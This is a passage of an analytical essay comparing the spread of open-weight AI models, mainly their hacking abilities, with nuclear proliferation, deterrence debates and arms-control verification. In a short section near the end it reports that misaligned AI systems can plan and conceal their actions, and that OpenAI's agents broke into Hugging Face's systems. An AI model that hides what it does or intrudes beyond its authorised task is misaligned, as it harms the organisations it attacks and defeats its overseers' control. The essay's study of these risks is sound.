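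UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test in July, found Kimi K3, an earlier version of the model, far behind the newest closed models on cyber tasks. The Decoder suggested this may be because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that distils Claude would collect few examples of the most dangerous skills. But three months later Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with further training, matched Mythos 5. If missing examples were the problem, Moonshot overcame it fairly quickly, at least up to the level of June's closed models.

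Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027, according to AISI. The measured lags of four to seven months support this, since counting from AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra would give a date between April and July 2027. The forecast depends on open-weight developers matching the latest jump in ability as quickly as they matched earlier ones, and they have not yet had time to do so.

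### Is five months comparable with 49?

The Soviet Union took about ten times as long to match the American bomb as Moonshot took to match Mythos 5. But the Soviet test only raised the number of nuclear states from one to two, while Moonshot published its weights and so made a comparable model available to everyone with suitable hardware.

The closest AI equivalent of the Soviet test is a second developer matching the first, and that can take even less time. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) rates GPT-5.5 as clearly weaker than Mythos Preview at turning software flaws into attacks, but about equal to an earlier version that Anthropic had used internally. Nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the open-weight lag, because more than eighty years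 after the first bomb, not everyone who wants one can obtain it.

Not everyone can run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. A company or a well-funded criminal group can rent that many, but a person with a home computer has to wait for a smaller model to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier models of up to a year earlier. That wait is at most about a quarter of the time the Soviet Union took to test an atomic bomb after the United States did.

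An AI leader also keeps more of an advantage than these lags suggest. The bomb was a single ability, so the American monopoly ended when the Soviet Union acquired it. An AI developer that loses its lead in one ability has usually gained a lead in another by then. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At that rate, a lead of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, so the advantage may be greater now. This advantage helps defenders who have access to the closed models, but the older abilities that have already spread remain just as dangerous.

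The lag in hacking may also be a poor guide to other dangers. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. A biological weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, so would-be attackers could still be years away from having one even if an open-weight model matched the best closed model in biology within months.

The true gap between the frontier and open-weight models is larger than the published figures, because researchers count from the day a frontier model is released, and its developer has had it for some time by then. The lag also depends on which model it is counted from. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new ranges, the lag behind Anthropic was seven months rather than five. Open-weight developers also have their models before they publish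 the weights. Moonshot published its weights 12 days after releasing its model, and it must have had a working version before the release. The start and end dates of the lag between the two companies are therefore both uncertain, unlike those of the lag between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests.

Most importantly, how far open-weight models lag depends on companies continuing to publish them. No nuclear state has ever put a bomb where anyone could copy it, but Moonshot and Zhipu release their best models for commercial reasons, and they could stop. Some companies already keep strong models closed. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's 2026 model Muse Spark as available only through supervised access, although Alibaba publishes many other models.

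If Moonshot alone stopped publishing, the lag might grow by only a month or two, because Zhipu was not far behind. A Chinese government ban on publishing the strongest models would increase it more, since Chinese companies made most of the leading open-weight models of 2026. The lag would then depend on how soon a developer in another country published an equally good model or someone stole one. Premise 4 is correct for hacking under present conditions, but those conditions include a few companies' commercial decision to publish their models, which they could reverse. Fissile material has stayed scarce for eighty years without depending on a decision of that kind.

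### What a few months allow

The United States had a nuclear monopoly for 49 months. In that time it proposed international control of the bomb without success, passed the Atomic Energy Act and built a network that could detect foreign tests. The lead was long enough to create new institutions, even though the CIA wrongly expected it to last several more years. A five-month lead is too short to pass most laws, let alone negotiate a treaty.

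The lead is long enough to repair a good deal of software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave companies that maintain important software access to Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available, and offered up to $100 million in credits for the work. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

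Epoch AI doubts that better AI explains the whole increase, because the programme also brought a surge in spending and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, heavily tested software that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But defenders benefit from the extra repairs whether they come from a better model or a bigger budget. They had about seven months between the start of the programme and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

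A security fix protects people only after they install it, and until then it can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Companies can shorten the delay more easily for a browser, which updates itself, than for equipment in a factory or a hospital.

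Restricting access to a closed model can preserve a lead only until an open-weight model catches up. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, and within about five months anyone abroad could download a model that matched Mythos on AISI's ranges.

Publication also lets defenders run the model privately. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. A hospital that needs a year to replace a vulnerable system would not finish within a lead of four to seven months, even if it started the day the closed model came out.

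## Whether more holders mean more danger

Even if an AI capability spreads sooner and further than the bomb did, its spread is not necessarily more dangerous. That conclusion also requires premise 5, that more holders mean more danger. The usual argument for this premise is that if every holder has some chance of causing a catastrophe, each new holder makes it more likely that somebody will. This assumes that holders act independently. Nuclear states do not, because they watch and fear one another, and neither do people who run copies of the same AI model, because the copies share the same faults.

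### The chance that somebody acts

Suppose that each of *N* holders has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, whatever the others do. One holder refrains with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Nobody knows the true value of *p* for nuclear states or for AI users, so the figures that follow are invented. Nine holders with a chance of 0.1 percent each give

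1 − 0.999^9 ≈ 0.9 percent

a year. Ten thousand holders who are each a hundred times less likely to act, at 0.001 percent, give

1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 9.5 percent.

Over ten years, the two figures rise to 8.6 and 63 percent. For the larger group to be no more dangerous than the nine nuclear states, each of its members would have to be about 1,100 times less likely to act than each of those states.

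An average can hide large differences between holders. If 9,990 of the ten thousand would never cause a catastrophe and the other ten each have a 1 percent chance of causing one in a given year, the combined yearly chance is still about 9.6 percent. That chance rises only if more dangerous users are added, however many harmless ones there are. The need for fissile material keeps nuclear weapons from almost everyone except states. Anyone can download a published AI model, so its users are a large, unselected group that is more likely to include somebody who wants a catastrophe.

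The result also changes if holders tend to act at the same time, for example because a war or an economic collapse makes all of them more reckless. The table shows this case with the same ten thousand holders and the same average chance of 0.001 percent, but with the risk concentrated in fewer years.

| When the risk occurs | Chance of a catastrophe in a given year | Average number of catastrophes in a year that has any |
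|---|---|---|
| Equally in every year | 9.5% | 1.05 |
| Only in one year out of ten | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Only in one year out of a hundred | 1.0% | 10 |

In each case, the long-run average is about one catastrophe per decade. But if the holders' behaviour is linked, catastrophes come in clusters, which may be harder to survive. One holder's behaviour can also change *p* for the others, for example when the others imitate its successful attack.

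The harm each catastrophe does matters as much as the number of catastrophes. In the invented example, the ten thousand holders cause about eleven times as many catastrophes as the nine. If a nuclear catastrophe killed a million people on average, an AI catastrophe would have to kill about 90,000 on average for the two groups to cause the same number of deaths over time.

### Waltz and Sagan

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz denied premise 5 even for nuclear weapons. He argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that getting the bomb makes a state and its enemies more cautious, so *p* falls as *N* rises.

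The argument starts from the premise that leaders go to war when they expect to win with bearable losses, and that they often miscalculate. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory, although each thought their forces were about equal. Nuclear weapons make that mistake harder to make. A leader does not have to compare armies to see that a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities, and even a small chance of that is a strong reason not to attack.

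A small state can therefore deter a large one if its nuclear force meets three requirements. Part of the force must seem able to survive an attack and strike back. The state must not have to fire early, in response to what may be a false alarm. And nobody must be able to set off a weapon by accident or without authority. Waltz thinks poor states can meet these requirements, because warheads are easy to hide and their owners have every reason to look after them. Ten real weapons and ten dummies might be enough. If deterrence failed anyway, Waltz expects that a few warheads would sober the leaders on both sides and end the fighting. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, describes this as a world of "safety nets beneath safety nets".

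Waltz concludes that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons is better than no spread. He also concludes that it is better than a rapid spread, because states need time to learn to live with the weapons. His argument therefore offers little reassurance about an AI capability that reaches thousands of holders within months.

The best-known reply is a chapter by the political scientist Scott Sagan in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book in which he and Waltz debate the question. Sagan argues that Waltz describes what a rational state should do, but military organisations with their own routines and interests control the weapons. He finds evidence against each of the three conditions that stable deterrence depends on.

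- A state must not attack while its rival is still building a bomb. Officers train to think about winning battles and leave the aftermath to politicians, so they are more likely than civilians to prefer a war now to a worse one later.
- The force must be able to survive an attack. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure means of retaliation until the early 1980s, partly because the armed forces gave it low priority. In 1967 the Egyptian air force lined up its planes wing to wing and ended its dawn patrols at 7:30 every morning. Israel attacked at 7:45 and destroyed most of them.
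- The weapons must be safe from accidents and false alarms. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American air defence officers heard that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack.

Sagan expects new nuclear states to have more accidents than the old ones. Many are poor, and those that build weapons in secret escape outside scrutiny. Some share a border with their main enemy and would have only minutes to judge a warning. Their leaders may also let junior commanders launch weapons if contact with the capital is lost, and domestic unrest can lead to reckless decisions. In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China fired a test missile carrying a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across its own territory.

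Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate "a completely unfair fight", because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. This matches the formula, in which even a very small *p* adds up over enough states and years. But the remark leaves out the conventional wars that nuclear weapons may have prevented, and Waltz sees preventing such wars as the weapons' main benefit.

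The historical record cannot settle the matter. Since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945, the nuclear states have had the bomb for roughly 500 years in total, counting each state's years separately, and none has used it in war. If the true chance were 0.6 percent per state per year, such a record would still have a probability of

(1 − 0.006)^500 ≈ 5 percent.

At that rate, nine states would have about a 5 percent chance of a nuclear attack each year. The record therefore fits both a very low risk and an alarming one. Most of that record comes from a world with two dominant powers. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that several regional rivalries at once may behave differently, and that theories of rational deterrence leave out important parts of the problem.

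Waltz is more persuasive about deliberate attacks, which leaders have so far avoided even in severe crises, but Sagan is more persuasive about accidents, because good intentions do not prevent them. Premise 5 is therefore probably true of nuclear accidents and uncertain for planned nuclear wars.

### Attackers without an address

Deterrence works on someone who has something to lose and expects the victim to find out who attacked. Waltz thought it very unlikely that a state would explode a bomb anonymously, because no government could be sure of staying unidentified. A weak nuclear state would even have to worry about being blamed for someone else's attack.

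Deterrence depends on having few suspects. After an anonymous nuclear explosion, investigators would begin with the nine nuclear-armed states and their stocks of nuclear material. Nobody has a list of the people who have downloaded an open-weight model, and most of them have no capital city or army to threaten. A criminal gang beyond the reach of its victims' police has little to fear from retaliation.

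Investigators can sometimes trace a cyberattack. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China broke into a network connected to the US government in October 2026. But a link to a country does not show that its government ordered the attack, and a government that doubts who was responsible will hesitate to retaliate. Deterrence can still discourage states from using AI for large, destructive attacks. It does much less against small groups, so their victims have to rely mainly on defence.

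The spread of AI could also weaken deterrence between nuclear states. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) argues that AI can combine data from satellites, drones and hacked phones to track targets that used to survive by moving and hiding, including missiles and submarines. If a state could find all its rival's weapons, it could hope to destroy them in a surprise attack, and the first of Waltz's three requirements would fail.

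In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined such a danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He called it a "safe first strike", in which whichever side attacked first would survive, so mutual fear could push both towards war. A first strike would be safe only if tracking were nearly perfect. Waltz recalls that in 1962 the US Air Force promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. Still, AI may raise *p* for the nine nuclear states without adding a tenth. A comparison that treats the two technologies as separate risks omits this possibility.

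### If a bomb needed no scarce material

In Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", Leó Szilárd thinks of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, as he really did, but also discovers that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The scenario is physically impossible, but it removes the need for fissile material while leaving everything else about the bomb unchanged.

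Szilárd would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government might then ban nuclear physics, but some of the displaced students and professors would work out the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. Once the secret was out, governments would have to confiscate glass, metal or batteries, which are everywhere. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed before people accepted constant surveillance and savage punishments, and he calls this the optimistic version, as opposed to a pessimistic one in which society collapses.

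Most people would never blow up a city, but Bostrom thinks a small fraction would, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He calls those who would help destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves "the apocalyptic residual". Even if only one person in ten million were willing to destroy a city, a world of eight billion would contain 800 such people. Security guarantees and treaties would not restrain them, because those work on governments.

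The danger depends as much on how easy a weapon is to make as on how much damage it does, so a technology can be ruinous if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm only moderately easy. Bostrom also imagines "moderately easy nukes", where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small and bulky bomb. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a disease that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably end within a few years.

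AI does not clearly meet either condition yet. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro make some cyberattacks cheap and easy, but a break-in at a small company does far less harm than a nuclear explosion. In biology the harm could be extreme, but no one has shown that making a pathogen is easy. Models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help with the core laboratory tasks, though later models may have changed that. Premise 5 is most worrying for biology, because a disease can spread by itself once one holder releases it, even if a thousand others act responsibly.

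### One developer is enough

Premise 5 applies to developers as well as attackers. If several companies have equally dangerous models and one publishes its weights, the others' caution no longer matters. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem. When any member of a group can act alone, the group is too likely to do something harmful, even if every member wants what is best for everyone.

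A simple model shows why. Let *V* be the true value of publishing a model, negative if it does more harm than good. Each of *N* developers estimates *V* with some random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*, a developer wrongly publishes a harmful model with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*). If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer does so is

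1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Then *F*(1) is about 0.84.

| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one publishes by mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 9 | 79% |
| 20 | 97% |

Even though no developer in this model is greedy or malicious, the most optimistic one makes the decision, and the most optimistic estimate in a large group is usually too high.

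Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a member of such a group should demand stronger evidence before acting. In their example, someone acting alone should go ahead if the estimate is above zero, but a member of a group of four should wait for an estimate above 1. They mention the secret of the hydrogen bomb, which perhaps four governments had kept until Howard Morland's article appeared in 1979. They also cite the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible and decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped to start the British project. He later concluded that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed.

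*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, objects that people who defied the majority have often done great good, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who pressed colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues themselves accept that more conformity might not have improved history on balance. But the curse matters most for acts that others cannot reverse. Hospitals could have stopped the hand-washing if Semmelweis had been wrong, whereas nobody can recall published model weights.

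One reader of that reply also points out that the theory assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. A company may publish an AI model for profit even if it judges the public risk correctly, so the chance that any one developer publishes could be higher than the theory implies. But developers read the same research and may make similar mistakes, which would make the number of developers matter less than the table suggests.

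### What one holder can do

Scientists know the immense effect of a single nuclear warhead fairly well from decades of tests, though they have occasionally been wrong. They expected the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 to release as much energy as 6 million tonnes of conventional explosive, or 8 million at most. It released the equivalent of 15 million, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, because one ingredient contributed far more energy than they had calculated. But even an explosion of the expected size would have destroyed any city.

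The number of holders is a crude measure of danger even for nuclear weapons. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, when fewer states had nuclear weapons than today. Waltz thought the strongest states posed the greatest dangers because they could do the most damage beyond their own borders. Holders of AI also differ widely in what they can do, from a developer with a million chips to a student with one copy of a model.

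The harm from AI is less direct. Gibbons observes that it occurs when people use a released model for malicious purposes on a large scale. The same model can answer customers' questions or plan a cyberattack, so testing the model alone cannot give a single measure of danger comparable to a warhead's explosive force.

Horowitz and Kahn call the strategic value of a first nuclear weapon binary, because a state either has the bomb or does not, and even the oldest and simplest bomb changes how other states treat its owner. They consider the value of AI continuous, because it depends on how well a model performs, as with aircraft carriers or engines. A country with a slightly worse model is only slightly worse off. If they are right, one more holder of an ordinary model changes international politics much less than one more nuclear state.

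However, the contrast is less sharp than this suggests. A first bomb is not a complete deterrent, as China's long wait for a secure force shows. And gradual improvement in AI can suddenly change what people can do. A model that gets most of the way through a network's defences may do little damage, while a slightly better one reaches the controls of a power station. The attacker then has a new ability, even though the model's test scores have risen only a little.

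Much stronger AI could remove the distinction. Horowitz and Kahn concede that *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven. Their caution was reasonable in June 2025, but AI has advanced quickly since then, and a comparison based only on today's models could soon be out of date. If superintelligence did give its first holder a lasting lead, the main danger would come from that holder, and the spread of older models would matter less.

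### The software flaws of October 2026

A defender can use a capable AI model to find and repair a flaw in a computer network before an attacker uses it. An additional nuclear weapon, by contrast, does not make any city harder to destroy. Bostrom suggests that no technology may ever protect well against nuclear explosions, which is why states rely on deterrence.

AI can help people both attack and defend software, as a case in October 2026 illustrates. On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Popular AI (2026), in a newsletter also called *PHP2Shell*, adds that the flaws had gone unrepaired for years, and that AI helped researchers turn them into working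 attacks and helped defenders test the fixes.

Although others had found the flaws first, attackers began trying to use them on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out, and mass activity followed soon afterwards (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). An operator that installed the fix on the day of its release had still been exposed for four days, and one that took another month was exposed for more than thirty. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Some operators took their websites offline as a precaution, so the outages do not show how many attacks succeeded. At least some did, since Corvin reports 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries.

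Wide access to AI models can help defenders and attackers at once. Suppose a thousand people, ten of them criminals, use equally good models to search for a thousand software flaws. If each person is equally likely to find any given flaw first, honest users will find about 990 first and report them, which greatly helps defenders. But criminals will find about ten first and may need only one, and some organisations will never install the fixes for the other 990.

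The AI researcher Nathan Lambert changed position somewhat after these events. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Lambert considered about as capable, had been available for over a month without much visible harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert still largely defends that view but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert now thinks that "fine" understates the expense and turbulence of the industry learning to work with software in a new way.

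Lambert gives two reasons not to expect a disaster. The first is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Someone with a working attack on the Firefox browser still has to get the victim to visit a particular website. The second is that defenders can use open-weight models too, which helps balance attack and defence. These are sensible points, but a month or two without a disaster is weak evidence of safety, since intruders often try to stay hidden.

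PHP2Shell is also only indirect evidence about open weights. OpenAI's frontier models are closed, so defenders can find serious flaws without published weights. Publishing weights gives the same ability to defenders who cannot get access to closed models and to attackers who would be refused it. Whether this makes the world safer depends mostly on how quickly people install patches.

So there is no general answer to whether premise 5 holds for cyber security. More holders may eventually make well-maintained software safer, after a dangerous period in which people find old flaws faster than they fix them. This reasoning is harder to apply to biology, because a programmer can write a fix in hours and computers can install it automatically, while a new vaccine takes much longer to test, manufacture and give to people.

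### Too few holders

Keeping the number of holders small has dangers of its own. Waltz thought that nuclear threats worked better when only one country had the bomb, and that Truman's threats may have helped get Soviet troops out of Iran's Azerbaijan region in 1946. When the Soviet Union became the second holder, the chance of a nuclear war rose from almost nothing, but the United States could no longer threaten others with impunity.

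Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the US president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. A chief executive cannot kill millions of people in half an hour, but can decide to release a model that may eventually harm as many. In both cases, people worry about giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

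Concentrated control of AI could be more useful to a ruler than a nuclear monopoly. Waltz suggests that a faction in a domestic power struggle would have no good target for a nuclear weapon. But a ruler can use AI to monitor the population, write propaganda and do work that would otherwise require the cooperation of many officials. A small group with far better AI than everyone else might therefore gain control of a country without destroying anything.

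The measures needed to keep a dangerous technology from spreading can add to this problem. In Bostrom's easy-nukes world, only constant surveillance would give governments much chance of stopping every attacker. Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, argues that anyone who looks for new advantages in stronger government should look just as hard for new disadvantages. A state could use the surveillance that detects every secret weapon to find every opponent too. Whether the surveillance is worth that risk depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how well surveillance would prevent it, and neither is known for AI.

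Restricting AI also means giving up more benefits than restricting nuclear weapons does. Horowitz and Kahn stress that AI is useful across the whole economy, whereas nuclear technology supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. They point out that training more physicists also makes it easier for a country to build weapons, yet nobody regulates physics degrees as weapons. A country can give up the bomb and still have nuclear power, but without advanced AI it would miss out on better software, medical research and much else.

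These benefits make it harder to justify limiting access to a general model because of a few dangerous uses. Together with the danger of monopoly, they also mean that the smallest number of holders is not always the safest. They do not show that AI is safe, since a technology can be both more useful and more dangerous than another.

### A danger to its own holder

A holder's good intentions guarantee less with AI than with a nuclear weapon. A nuclear weapon can explode by accident, but a *misaligned* AI system, which pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend, can make plans and hide what it is doing. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems even though OpenAI had no quarrel with Hugging Face.

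Misalignment also means that the risks from different holders are not independent. Copies of a published model are identical, so if training has left a dangerous tendency in one, they all have it, and the same unusual situation could trigger many of them at once. This resembles the last row of the table of linked risks, where most years have no catastrophes but a bad year has many. Ten thousand holders of one model may therefore be in more danger of a simultaneous failure than the same number using many different models.

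The most capable models may be the most dangerous if they are misaligned, and their developers run them before anyone else does. A misaligned model could therefore cause a catastrophe while only its developer has it, and preventing theft or publication would not stop that. The number of developers still matters, because a company with rivals close behind has less time to check its models.

The Manhattan Project faced a similar decision. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what the project's leaders would have done if the calculations had left a 1 percent chance of destroying all life, and settling the question would have taken another ten years. They would have had an overwhelming reason to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

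## Which nuclear controls could work for AI

Governments began looking for something stronger than secrecy before the Soviet test of 1949. From 1946 on, they considered putting atomic energy under international ownership, shared peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for restraint, sent inspectors into nuclear plants and refused to supply countries they distrusted. Each measure relied on facts about nuclear technology or the states that wanted it, and only some of those facts hold for AI. The choice of measure also depends on whom it is supposed to stop. A rival government can train its own models, but it can also sign a treaty. A criminal gang can't sign a treaty, and because it can't train its own models, it depends on ones that others have built.

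### An international owner

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the US government published in March 1946, argued that inspectors could not police national nuclear industries that were free to make fissile material. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, while national governments kept safer work such as medical research. A country would then violate the agreement just by building its own enrichment plant, and nobody would have to prove what the plant was for.

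The financier Bernard Baruch took a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. His version added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto.

According to Hatz's survey, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the failure on growing Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring, while Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. That fear was reasonable, because Soviet scientists would have had to stop work while the Americans kept their know-how and, for a time, their weapons.

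Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless find some hope in the episode. They argue that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the bomb made people take seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive, and that influential Americans considered giving up their nuclear monopoly. If a crisis over AI made governments similarly receptive, a plan already worked out would have a better chance than one drafted in a hurry. But the period of openness about nuclear weapons ended without an agreement, so the case shows only that governments will discuss such plans.

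International ownership of frontier AI is at least physically conceivable, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre. It would restrain rival states and also help against small groups, since no company could publish the weights of a new frontier model on its own. Hatz says that Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the 1946 idea of international ownership for emerging technologies, while admitting that it has no modern precedent.

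The politics look harder than in 1946. Only one government had the bomb then, and it could offer to give it up. Today several companies in rival countries have models at or near the frontier, and investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). China would have to trust an authority created while American companies were ahead, and Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that a rival will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in another country's lead. The authority would also have no control over models that people had already downloaded.

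### Restraint in exchange for technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required less. Members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspection of their civilian programmes. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The bargain could work because a country can get most of the benefit of nuclear power without the means to make a bomb. Klyman and Piliero point out that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. The partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium itself. AI has no such line between peaceful and dangerous versions. A model that helps chemists design drugs may also help someone design a poison.

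Supervised access is the nearest substitute. A country that used a foreign developer's closed model would get most of the economic benefit without holding the weights, much as a country that buys reactor fuel doesn't need an enrichment plant. Hatz describes a similar proposal by O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's programme. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out.

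Two things reduce the value of what such a club could offer. First, anyone can download a model that is only months behind the best closed ones, so a government would give up little by refusing the deal. Second, a customer has to trust the supplier not to cut off its access, and in June 2026 every user of Anthropic's newest models was cut off. A country that relied on a closed model could lose it within hours, whereas a power station that already has its fuel can keep running for a while after a quarrel with the supplier.

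The treaty also needed the superpowers to agree. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. That may be too pessimistic about an agreement to keep dangerous models from small groups, since neither Washington nor Beijing gains when a criminal gang acquires a better hacking model. The two governments could agree to stop their companies from publishing models above some level of danger, even while competing in everything else. Beijing would have to give up more, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models and win users by doing so.

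The nuclear agreements that serve as models for AI controls are in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The paper also suggests that governments might find it easier to cooperate on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on either subject separately.

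### What inspectors can count

IAEA inspectors check whether a country has diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. They do much of this by accounting. For each plant and period, they work out

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The answer should be zero apart from measurement error, because uranium and plutonium do not vanish. But in a big plant, the error can matter. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within one percent, its records could be off by 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and visits.

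An inspector of data centres could keep similar accounts of computing time. Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and that its logs explain 95 percent of their time. The unexplained 5 percent amounts to

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 0.05 = 2 × 10^18 operations a second,

enough for a secret training run of 10^26 operations in about 19 months. A company with a million chips could finish one in 58 days. Scattered spare hours would be awkward to use for a single run, but the sum shows that the logs have to become more complete as companies buy more chips.

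In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) complains that people who apply nuclear verification to AI often confuse the IAEA's work with arms control. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms-control inspectors check whether a rival state is keeping to limits both sides have negotiated, for example on missiles or tests. Checking that Malaysian data centres are not hosting secret training runs would resemble the IAEA's work. Enforcing a limit on American and Chinese frontier models would be arms control, with each government inspecting its main competitor.

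Such inspection has worked before. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors were stationed outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Each side could check what left the other's factory without seeing how the missiles were made. Training runs are harder to inspect this way because a finished model can leave a data centre as a file, and the file's size reveals little about what the model can do.

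*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses as its test case an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. AI companies and data centres would keep tamper-evident records. A joint office would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement's only purpose would be to give each side warning, so that neither had to prepare constantly for a surprise, and it would not cap anyone's abilities.

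Daley objects that evidence of compliance also exposes secrets. Logs detailed enough to rule out a hidden training run may reveal how a company trains its models. Special hardware might prove how a chip had been used without disclosing the training method, but a rival with good AI could still infer more from the evidence than the company meant to share. If the parties release less, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use it to demand stricter checks.

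Daley's example is the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on this and other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

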